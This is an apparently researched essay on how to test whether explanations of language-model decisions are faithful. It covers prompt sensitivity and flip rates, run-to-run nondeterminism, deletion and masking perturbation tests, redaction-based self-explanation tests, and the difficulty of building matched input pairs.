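Kindermans and colleagues ran the experiment on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. Plain gradients gave identical results for both versions, but gradients multiplied by inputs did not. Integrated Gradients, which measures importance against a reference input, gave identical results when the reference was a black picture but not when it was a picture made of zeros. When the researchers used a hand-drawn cat as the constant, a cat appeared in several methods' explanations of why the network had recognised a digit.

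Nobody can object here that the reasoning changed, but it is less clear that every failure shows unfaithfulness. Integrated Gradients measured importance relative to two different pictures, because zero means black on the first scale and white on the second. Passing doesn't prove much either. Plain gradients passed because they depend only on parts of the network that the shift didn't change, and they came last in Manna and Sett's test.

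Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, extend the idea to models with built-in symmetries. Such a model gives exactly the same output after certain changes to the input, such as starting a heartbeat recording at a different point in the cycle. Because this holds for every input, it is a much stronger guarantee than finding one pair with matching outputs. If the important part of the recording moves, the explanation's highlighting should move with it. In one of their examples, an image classifier gave exactly the same probability to a picture of a T-shirt before and after one of these changes, but the explanation changed when it shouldn't have.

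Ordinary language has few symmetries of this kind. A program that only counts words gives the same result if the words are shuffled, but language models are sensitive to word order. A researcher could copy Kindermans and colleagues by adding a constant to every embedding and having the model subtract it at the first step. That would test whether the attribution method is sensitive to how the model encodes words. But robustness tests of language models compare different wordings, and this method wouldn't provide two wordings that the model is certain to process in the same way.

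### Impossible in what sense?

It is possible in principle to find pairs that a model reasons about in the same way. Kindermans and colleagues proved that their network recognised a digit in the same way for both versions without needing to know how it did so. Knowing that two calculations match requires less than knowing what either does, so the circularity described at the start can be avoided.

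Someone who can only submit text and read the answers can't be certain that the reasoning was the same, because different internal calculations could have produced any set of answers she collects. She can still gather evidence, for example by raising the income to $80,000 in both wordings of the loan application and checking whether the model now approves both. If it approves only one, income probably played a different part in the two rejections. But this check is itself a perturbation test, and it needs matched pairs.

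Ju and colleagues see no compelling reason for researchers to restrict themselves in this way when they can inspect the model. They argue that deep networks are opaque because their calculations are too complicated to follow, even though researchers can access them. With full access, the obstacle is practical but still large. None of the remedies above can establish that a language model reasoned the same way about two ordinary sentences, and Sun still described faithfulness as an open validation problem in November 2026. Until a remedy can do this, a poor robustness score shows that the model and the explanation method are unstable in combination, but researchers need further evidence before blaming the method.

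## How far can rewording alone change a language model's answer?

A robustness test can use a pair of inputs only if the model gives much the same output for both. If rewording the loan application had turned the rejection into an approval, the researcher could not have used that pair. Researchers call it prompt sensitivity when a model's output changes because of wording or formatting that leaves the meaning the same. They often measure it by the flip rate, the share of items on which the answer changes after an edit.

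### Spaces, punctuation and phrasing

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 study in which Sclar and colleagues varied the separators, capital letters and spacing in prompts. The largest gap in accuracy they found between equivalent formats was 76 percentage points, as Sadrieh (2026) recounts in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*. The models in that study are now old.

Somewhat later models had the same weakness. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst character was 18 to 29 percentage points for three small open models and 46 for GPT-4o, which scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". GPT-4o averaged 69.3%, so the question mark was unusually bad.

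Small changes to a prompt can change a model's answer partly because most models read text in chunks called tokens, and a stray space can change where one chunk ends and the next begins. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), researchers added spaces, tabs and line breaks to the end of 164 programming problems. One model solved 34% of the problems with the best ending and none with the worst.

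These studies report accuracy, but a robustness test depends on whether individual answers change. If a rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports that paraphrasing questions about microscope slides had no detectable effect on models' accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Shifting the order of the answer options did lower accuracy.

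Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) made the most careful measurements of paraphrasing in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They used GPT-4.1-mini to write several paraphrases of each question, discarded any that shared too many words with the original, and used two automatic checks to remove any that changed the meaning. Then they compared each model's result on the original question with its most common result across all the wordings. These are their figures for GPT-4.1.

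| Questions | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common result | Questions where the two results differ | Questions with any disagreement between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |

On SimpleQA, accuracy barely changed, but nearly a third of the questions got conflicting results. The real instability may be greater, because two different wrong answers count as the same result here. But some paraphrases may have been faulty. When people judged whether about 1,250 of the pairs asked exactly the same thing, agreement ranged from 92% to 98% across the datasets, so bad paraphrases could account for much of a 3% flip rate.

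Sadrieh tested four models and found that 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the combination of phrasing and example. A phrasing that changed the answer to one question often had no effect on another, so researchers can't rely on one way of rewording to leave every answer unchanged.

### Retelling a moral dilemma

Many of the decisions people want explained are matters of judgment, without the right answers that exam questions have. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to write eleven edited versions of each post.

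Three of the edits altered the surface of the story by removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail such as the time of day, or adding an irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather. Two changed the point of view, by retelling the story in the third person or by keeping the first person but replacing the forum's slang with "Am I at fault?" The other six were attempts at persuasion, such as adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted."

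Two reviewers checked whether each of 100 edited dilemmas kept its core conflict, changed only in the intended feature and still read naturally. Both judged that all 100 kept the core conflict, and 94% passed every check. The remaining problems were small, such as a shift in tone or an awkwardly placed sentence.

Four models then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. They could also decline to give a verdict. A flip meant that the verdict on an edited post differed from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original. The last column below shows how often those three runs disagreed with each other.

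| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion | Unedited runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva understate the effect of surface edits when they conclude that these edits do little beyond the models' ordinary inconsistency. They base this on averages: the flip rate for surface edits was 7.5%, and the disagreement between unedited runs was 8.3%. But GPT-4.1 flipped almost twice as often after surface edits as its unedited runs disagreed. The disagreement rate in the last column also counts a post if any of three runs differed, while the flip rate gives each edited post only one chance to differ. One more run on an unedited post would disagree with the majority less often than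 the rate in that column.

The point-of-view edits had a much larger effect, with an average flip rate of 24.3%. Some of those flips may be reasonable, since Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a retelling can subtly change how responsible someone seems, even if the conflict is the same. The persuasion edits add information, so flips there are weaker evidence of prompt sensitivity. In one case, the narrator questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one, but three blamed him when his closing question was changed to "I don't think I did anything wrong here."

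Changes to the instructions mattered about as much as changes to the story. On 100 unedited posts, moving the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task, changed 22.5% of verdicts. Asking for the explanation before the verdict, rather than after, changed 22.8%. This makes self-explanations harder to test, because the way a researcher asks for an explanation can change the decision she wants explained.

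### Asking the same question twice

A model's answer can also change when the input stays the same. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. The output often varies even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token and so should give the same output for the same input every time.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces differences between answers to the same prompt mainly to how servers group requests. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of a sum can affect its result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which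 the user can't see or control. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may diverge.

Engineers at the company asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. The model then wrote that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other 8. When the engineers made the calculations add numbers in the same order every time, all 1,000 answers were the same, but one set of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

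Answers to test questions vary too. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each at temperature zero. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions about following directions, but on only 50% of college mathematics questions. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of the same coding tasks at temperature zero. For each of two models, between 11% and 13% of the tasks passed in one run and failed in the other.

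Many newer models don't let users set the temperature to zero. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) used GPT-5, which was one of these models, to mark student assignments. It gave the same total mark in all five runs for 13% of students, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. But the lack of a temperature setting doesn't always make a model less consistent. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), the results of nine models without this setting were as stable across repeated measurements as those of a model set to zero.

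A researcher who runs each wording once will count some run-to-run variation as prompt sensitivity. Faghih and colleagues used deterministic settings to rule this out, but those settings don't guarantee identical answers from a model run on a company's servers, so their figures for the GPT models may include some of this variation. Running the original wording several times would show how much.

### Is the model unstable, or the scoring?

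Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to rewording comes from how researchers score answers. One common method picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability, instead of using the answer the model writes. Another searches the written answer for an expected pattern, and may mark "The capital is Paris" wrong because the expected pattern is a single letter.

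Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions in 12 prompt templates and scored the answers both by older methods and with a second language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2, a small Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the older scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the second model judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) supports this result with 140,000 answers from four models, in which the effect of formatting on accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could extract an answer from the text.

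This is a good reason to distrust the largest figures, perhaps including some of the gaps between separator characters, but it doesn't remove the problem for robustness tests. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets. For 73% of questions, all 12 templates led to the same mark. They present this as evidence that templates have little effect, which is fair for comparing models' average scores. But on the other 27% of questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, and this rose to 48% on a set of very difficult science questions.

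Evidence that better models are less sensitive to rewording is mixed. Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen 3 models of six sizes and found that larger ones were more consistent on average, as were models that wrote out a long chain of thought. On GSM8K, the share of questions where the original result differed from the most common one fell from 17.7% for the smallest model to 4.1% for the largest. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models and also found that larger ones were less sensitive. But Su and colleagues found no such improvement between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. On one benchmark, the larger model's scores varied by 40 points and the smaller model's by 29. In the moral dilemmas, four models built to reason at length still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the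 instructions changed.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 prompts about whom a model should protect and found no reliable shift in how often four models made a particular choice. Like accuracy, this overall rate could hide changes in individual answers. The newest models in Faghih and colleagues' study date from 2025, and today's best models may well do better on the same questions.

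### What happens to the pairs that flip

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that prompt sensitivity undermines the prediction assumption behind robustness tests. They say the range of inputs that count as similar for a language model can be so narrow that removing a comma may put an input outside it. They say researchers should measure prompt sensitivity as a separate source of variation instead of assuming that two inputs are similar. They also warn against treating the output of a single run as definitive evidence about faithfulness.

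Their recommendation is sound, but a flipped answer doesn't refute the prediction assumption, which ties similar decisions to similar reasoning. If a comma changes the decision, the assumption implies that it changed the reasoning too, which may be true. The flip does show that people are poor judges of which inputs a model will treat alike. Researchers usually discard input pairs that produce a flip, which changes what the test measures.

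Suppose a researcher rewords 100 loan applications and the model's decision flips on 20 of them. She discards those 20 and compares the explanations for the other 80 before and after the rewording. If the explanation changes in 8 cases, she reports a failure rate of 10%. Even if she judged all 80 correctly, she doesn't know how many of the 20 discarded cases were also failures, so the explanation method's true failure rate across the 100 applications could be anything from 8% to 28%.

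The discarded pairs probably differ from the rest. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts blaming no one flipped 54% of the time, while verdicts blaming the other party flipped 9% of the time. A model that gave varied verdicts on the original post was also about twice as likely to change its verdict after an edit. At a bank, the discarded applications would mostly be borderline. Those applicants especially need an accurate explanation, because a small change might have got them the loan.

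Discarding pairs where the decision flips can also distort comparisons between models. If one loan model flips on 5 of 100 pairs and another on 40, the researcher tests the second model's explanations only on the 60 applications where it was steadiest. That alone could give its explanations the better score. Keeping the flipped pairs wouldn't help, because a faithful explanation may have to change when the decision does.

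A researcher can at least report the flip rate next to the robustness score, and run each wording several times so that her choice of pairs doesn't depend on one unlucky run. In a perturbation test, a decision that flips when the income changes might also have flipped after a harmless rewording, so some researchers compare the results against a paraphrase baseline.

The 80 remaining pairs may also be less stable than they look. Qin and colleagues estimated how much each combination of words in a question, such as "lay" and "eggs", contributed to a model's answer. They made small changes to the prompt around the question, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In their case studies, the effects of 60% to 80% of the most influential combinations reversed, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the answer stayed the same. They calculated these effects by masking words, so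 the result partly depends on how models handle incomplete questions.

### When are two long answers similar?

So far, "the same output" has meant the same label, option or number. Long answers have no such unit to compare, and almost no two would count as the same if their text had to be identical. Atil and colleagues ran GPT-4o ten times on questions about following directions. It chose the same option in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, but produced exactly the same text for only 46%. Longer outputs tended to be less stable.

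Counting shared words is less strict, but the result is as hard to interpret here as it is for self-explanations. In one demonstration in *LLMbench* (2026), adding a full stop to a prompt produced an essay that shared only 33% of its words with the original essay, but a second essay from the unchanged prompt might have differed just as much.

Comparing the content of answers is closer to what a researcher wants, but she still has to decide which content matters. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) repeatedly gave models the same customer feedback and had them list its main themes. It scored how much the themes changed between runs, with 0 meaning no change. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.616 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.706. Yet the themes that recurred in Claude Fable 5's lists always kept the same order, so its answers were perfectly stable if judged only by order.

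People also disagree about which verdict a response gives. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva let models respond to the dilemmas with free-form advice, and two people sorted 100 of the responses into the five verdicts. The two agreed on 66% of the responses, and on 89% when the only question was whether the advice blamed the narrator.

The same choice arises if the loan model writes letters. Two letters might both reject the applicant, but one might suggest waiting a year and the other asking for a smaller loan. If the researcher compares only the decisions, she will keep this pair and may penalise the explanation method for giving different explanations for different advice. If she also requires the advice to match, she will discard more pairs, and her score will depend even more on the applications where the model responded consistently.

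## What goes wrong when words are removed or masked?

In the simplest perturbation test, the researcher deletes the words that the explanation cites and checks whether the model's output changes. Perturbation tests don't need two inputs that the model treats alike.

Suppose an applicant writes, "I earn $28,000 and want to borrow $15,000 this year", and the loan model gives rejection a probability of 0.90. An attribution ranks "$28,000" as the most important word. When the researcher deletes it, the probability falls to 0.60. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) calls this drop of 0.30 the comprehensiveness score. A high score suggests that the model relied on the word. The researcher then keeps only "$28,000" from the full sentence, and the probability is 0.75. The drop from the original 0.90, which is 0.15, is the sufficiency score. A low sufficiency score is better, because it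 means the word is almost enough to produce the rejection by itself.

An attribution scores every word, so the researcher has to decide how many of the top-scoring words to delete. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) avoids a single cut-off when testing explanations of image classifiers. It replaces small squares of a picture with random values, starting with the most important, and averages the drop in the classifier's score after each replacement. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve. DeYoung and colleagues adapted it to text by deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. In the applicant's ten-word sentence, the last three steps delete one, two and five words. If the probability of rejection falls from 0.90 to 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, the drops are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, which average 0.40.

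*Normalized AOPC* (2024) warns against comparing these averages between models, because the highest and lowest possible scores depend on the model. If a model's decision depends on one word, deleting that word can cause a large drop in the model's confidence. If another model relies on evidence that appears in several places, no explanation of its decision can score as well.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also give conflicting scores to the same explanation. Suppose the application mentions an old unpaid debt, and either the debt or the low income is enough for a rejection. An explanation that cites only the income has almost perfect sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness is about zero because the debt still causes a rejection after the income is removed. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that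 the two measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the choice between measures has to be justified by the explanation's purpose. In the United States, lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. An applicant with two problems to fix needs to know about both, so comprehensiveness matters more to her.

### Text unlike anything in training

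After the researcher deletes the top five words, the applicant's sentence might read "I and to this year". This is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the text the model learned from. If the model then gives rejection a lower probability, the cause may be the missing mention of income or the broken sentence.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) credit Hooker and colleagues with the clearest earlier version of this objection, but they don't think it is strong enough. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the drop. A model trained on altered sentences might have responded differently, but it would be a different model.

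Their own objection is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data. But on inputs unlike that data, the output depends heavily on chance factors in training, such as the model's random starting weights. Hase and colleagues call scores computed from such inputs "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg, because they don't convey the kind of information people expect.

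One example is a BERT model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. A researcher measures a word's importance by how much the model's predicted probability drops when the word is replaced with the mask token, a special symbol for a missing word. The symbol never appeared in the classification data, so the model didn't learn from that data how to classify it. Suppose two copies of the model both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one happens to give the mask 0.90 and the other 0.20. The importance of "good" is then 0.05 in the first copy and 0.75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

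As a remedy, Hase and colleagues add a copy of each training text that keeps the same label but has between 50% and 95% of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. On texts with missing words, the retrained models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than the standard ones.

The explanation scores changed too. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 52 points to 36 after retraining. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs can heavily influence the scores, since it is easier to push a model's confidence to an extreme with text unlike its training data. This probably explains part of the drop. But the retrained model has also been trained to answer from fragments, so its confidence should fall less when words are removed, even if the original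 scores were sound.

This remedy is rarely available for a deployed language model. A bank that pays to use another company's model usually can't retrain it. The company could, but it would need labelled examples of each of the countless tasks a general-purpose model handles. Retraining also means testing a different model, as when researchers harden a model for a robustness test. *ICE* makes this point about F-Fidelity, a related method that fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on altered inputs. F-Fidelity shows how faithful an explanation would be if the model understood such inputs, but an auditor wants to know about the model that customers are using.

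A researcher who can't retrain the model can still choose the least disruptive way to remove words. Hase and colleagues compared five ways on BERT and RoBERTa by removing random words and measuring the loss of accuracy. The two least disruptive were replacing a word with the mask token and blocking attention to it, which leaves the word in place but stops the rest of the model from using it.

This advice doesn't carry over well to newer models. BERT was originally trained largely to guess masked words, whereas most current language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. *ICE* tested GPT-2, an early autoregressive model, on film reviews. The words that an attribution ranked highest beat random words 59.8% of the time when the other words were deleted, but only 12.9% when they were masked.

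### Choosing the winner by choosing the edit

Ju and colleagues showed that which attribution method scores best can depend on how words are removed. They compared three methods on a BERT model that labels film-review sentences as positive or negative. Leave-one-out scores each word by deleting it. Marg replaces each word with words that BERT predicts are likely in its place. HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding, a filler token normally used to bring short texts up to a fixed length.

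They then scored all three methods with three versions of the perturbation test. Higher scores are better in every column, but the padding scores are on a different scale because that version alters the words ranked least important.

| Attribution method | Delete important words | Replace important words | Pad unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
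| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each attribution method scores best on the version of the test that most resembles how it works. Ju and colleagues explain that a perturbation test is itself an attribution method. For example, a test that deletes one word and measures the drop in the model's confidence is the leave-one-out method. A high score therefore shows that two attribution methods agree, but since neither is known to be right, it doesn't show that either is faithful.

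They conclude that researchers should not use these tests to rank attribution methods at all, but their results are also compatible with a milder conclusion. HEDGE ranked last under both deletion and replacement, and ranked first only in a test they designed to favour it. A difference between two methods that appears under several kinds of edit is better evidence than one that appears under a single kind, especially if the edits don't resemble either method.

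Researchers still have no standard way to remove or mask words. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) blocks attention to words, because deleting them would shift the position of everything after them. *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces words with blank space. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with the token that marks the end of a text. Its method performed best in all 80 reported comparisons, but they all used this replacement, so we don't know whether the result would hold with another.

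*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing methods only under identical edits. This is necessary for a fair comparison but not enough, because Ju and colleagues used identical edits for all methods within each column, and the edit still favoured one method.

*ICE* recommends using at least two kinds of edit. In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive, and an attribution picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the probability to 0.72. Replacing them with words from other reviews produces "gorgeous a seductive an" and lowers it to 0.61. The two chosen words beat 92% of random pairs when the other words are deleted, but only 68% when they are replaced.

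The gap was much larger in some of the experiments. For Llama 3.2 on a dataset of sentence pairs, an attribution beat random words 86.4% of the time under deletion but 42.6% under replacement, a change from clearly faithful to worse than chance. Replacement isn't always the harder test, since the same model's figure on long film reviews rose from 71.3% under deletion to 91.8% under replacement. For another model, Qwen 2.5, the two edits gave almost the same figure on the sentence pairs, about 77%. *ICE* treats such agreement as strong evidence of faithfulness. Agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone, but both edits produce text that nobody would write, so both could mislead in the same direction.

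### When the answer doesn't change

Sometimes a researcher removes the words that ought to matter most and the model still gives the same answer. Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model on RACE, a set of English exams with a passage, a question and four possible answers. It was right 65.7% of the time. They then deleted the questions, leaving only the passages and possible answers. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, far above the 25% that random guessing would give. It kept 68.4% of its right answers and 55.4% of its wrong ones, and in most cases where the answer stayed the same, its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

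No person would answer an exam this way, and Ju and colleagues used the result to argue that human reasons are a poor standard for judging explanations. The result also shows how hard an unchanged answer is to interpret. The model could answer without the question, but it might still have used the question when it was there and relied on the passage only when it wasn't. An explanation that cited a word in the question could therefore have been faithful, even though removing the question didn't change the answer.

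Large language models may also ignore the input and answer from knowledge gained in training, according to Herrewijnen and colleagues. Models may still predict a text's sentiment after every word that expresses sentiment has been removed, and they answer questions even when the information needed is missing. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore consider masking unsuitable for language models, but they add that this behaviour can itself be evidence of unfaithfulness. If a model gives the same answer without the words that an explanation identifies as important, the explanation doesn't reflect the real basis of the answer.

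Whether an unchanged answer counts against an explanation depends on what the explanation claims and what the edit removed. Suppose the loan model cites low income, and the researcher deletes "$28,000" from an application that also says "I work part-time as a cashier". The model could still infer a low income from the job and reject the application for the reason it gave, so the unchanged answer doesn't count against the explanation. If the researcher deleted the job too, the model might reject the application for a different reason, because the edit left it with no stated income.

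If the explanation is that the decision depended on the income, an unchanged answer shows that the explanation is false, provided the edited application contains no other clue to the income and no new reason to reject it. If the explanation is only that the income counted against the applicant, an unchanged answer is much weaker evidence against it, because the unpaid debt could have been enough for a rejection on its own.

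The model may also refuse to answer. In a 2023 study, Huang and colleagues tried to test ChatGPT's explanations of its sentiment judgements, but the model tended not to call a text positive or negative when information was missing. A refusal changes the output, but it doesn't fit a measure that requires a probability for the original answer.

### Redacting the words a model names

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, turned this reluctance to answer into a test. They asked a model to classify a text and then list the most important words, without which nobody could determine the sentiment. They replaced the listed words with "REDACTED" and gave the text to the model in a new conversation, where it couldn't see its earlier answer. Both times, the model could answer "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown". The explanation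 passed if the model could no longer classify the text. In a second version, the model did the redacting itself.

The wording of the request deals with one of the difficulties above. The model has to list words without which the task is impossible, so an answer that stays the same when those words are removed or masked contradicts its explanation. But the model may still have used them. A long film review can express the same opinion a dozen times, and a model that lists five of those places will fail the test even if it used all five.

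Madsen and colleagues tested five models from 2023 on four tasks, using only the texts that each model had classified correctly. The results followed no simple pattern. The larger Llama 2 model listed the necessary words reliably for a simple reading task and for judging whether one text follows from another, but not for film reviews. Mistral, a much smaller model, was far better than the others at listing the necessary words in film reviews. Falcon 40B did best on the reviews when the models did their own redacting. Rewording the prompts made little difference for the larger Llama 2 model, the only one they tested this way.

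These models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the design has a weakness that would also affect newer models. The prompt includes a warning that some words may be redacted and offers "unknown" as an answer. A model might answer "unknown" because the text contains several redactions, even if the remaining words make the sentiment obvious. Redacting the same number of unimportant words would show how often this happens.

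Madsen and colleagues argue that the marker doesn't create out-of-distribution inputs, because the results were similar when the model inserted the marker itself. They reason that text the model writes must be in-distribution. But a model can follow an instruction to produce strange text, and the marker could have distorted both versions of the test in the same way.

### Keeping the same number of words

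In 2023, Zhao and Aletras tried to repair the test by making the removal less abrupt. Their soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency remove each word with a probability that depends on its importance score, instead of deleting a fixed share of the top words. For sufficiency, the probability of keeping a word equals its score, so a word that scores 0.9 is kept nine times out of ten. The test removes a word by setting its embedding to zero. For comprehensiveness, the probabilities are reversed, so important words are the most likely to be removed.

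Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that soft sufficiency rewards methods for giving high scores to every word. On a set of long film reviews, one method kept an average of 8 words per review, several others kept about 20, and random scores kept 80. With so many words left, the random scores got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, better than every method except Huang and Chan's own, which got 0.138 and kept 62 words. Integrated Gradients, for example, got 0.089.

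Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same number of words on average. It raises a method's scores to a power, α, chosen to produce the required average. Suppose a method gives four words scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. These add up to 2, so the test keeps two of the four words on average. Setting α to 2 changes the scores to 0.81, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.01. The test then keeps about a third of the words on average, and their ranking stays the same. They repeat the test for averages from 5% to 95% and combine the results.

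With this correction, random scores came last on average for soft sufficiency on both models tested. For soft comprehensiveness, random scores still beat three of the eight attribution methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when the target was above about 50% of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context or because the methods rank the top words badly.

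Their own method had the best average soft comprehensiveness on both models. They acknowledge that its design suits this kind of measure and may be less suited to tests based on ranking, a pattern Ju and colleagues would predict. The correction also does not solve the original problem, because a text with some of its embeddings set to zero is still unlike anything the model learned from.

### Filling the gaps with fluent text

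Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, address that problem by replacing words with others that fit. They train a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that it suits a given label. An attribution method picks the 10% of tokens in a review that it ranks as most important, and the editor replaces them to turn a positive review negative or a negative one positive. If the model under study doesn't change its answer, the editor tries again with 20%, and so on up to 50%. They consider the best attribution method to be the one that needs the fewest tokens replaced to change the answer.

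They measured how surprising each edited text was to the model, and counted it as out-of-distribution if it was more surprising than 99% of ordinary sentences from the dataset. They tested two versions of Gemma, one fine-tuned to classify the texts and one trained to follow instructions in general. These are the shares of film-review sentences that counted as out-of-distribution when a gradient-based attribution chose which words to edit.

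| Way of altering the words | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-following Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent replacement (three editors) | 0.4% to 1.1% | 1.4% to 8.3% |
| Deletion | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Blocking attention | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% |

For the instruction-following model, which is closer to the models people use, fluent replacement is clearly the least disruptive. The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take them to mean that fine-tuning makes a model more resilient to damaged text. But they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erases the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect such damage. If so, the measure may not work on the fine-tuned model.

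Fluent replacement also gave more consistent results. For the instruction-following model, the three editors produced mostly similar rankings of the attribution methods, while the rankings from deletion, masking and blocked attention often differed from those and from one another. However, the editors were trained on the same task in the same way, so they could share a bias. When the instruction-following model sorted news articles by topic, no attribution method consistently beat random choice.

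A fluent edit replaces some words with others, and the editor is meant to choose replacements that change the answer. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the editor may find shortcuts that flip the label. In the loan application, an editor could replace "this year" with "against my $2 million house", and the model might then approve the loan. The sentence would read naturally, but the approval wouldn't show that "this year" contributed to the original rejection.

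## Why is it hard to change one property of a text and nothing else?

The edit that added a $2 million house was fluent, but it changed several things at once by removing the date of the loan, offering the bank security and making the applicant rich. In a matched pair, only the tested property may differ. The two texts should be about the same length, equally fluent and equally natural in their setting. The task should be equally difficult with both, and the correct answer should stay the same unless the tested property changes it. Both texts should also imply the same facts about everything else.

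### What a name implies

Suppose a model that screens job applications never mentions race in its explanations, and a researcher wants to test whether race influences its decisions. She changes only the name on an application, from Emily to Latoya. A reader will probably infer that the applicant is Black instead of white, but may also make different guesses about the applicant's age, where she grew up, how much money her parents had and what kind of school she went to. The new name may also be rarer in the model's training data or take up more tokens. If the model now rejects the application, any of these differences could be the reason.

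She could keep the name and add "I am a Black woman" to one version and "I am a white woman" to the other. That makes race explicit, but few applicants write such a sentence, and the model may treat the application as a test of discrimination. The original pair is enough to test whether names affect decisions, but not to show that the model relied on race and that its explanation concealed this.

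The requirements are also harder to meet together than separately. Suppose an edit must preserve the text's length, fluency, naturalness, difficulty, correct answer and implied facts, and half of all candidate edits meet each condition. If the six conditions are independent, (1/2)⁶ of edits, or one in 64, meet all of them, so a researcher would need about 6,400 candidates to get 100 matched pairs. Even if 90% of edits met each condition, only 53% would meet all six.

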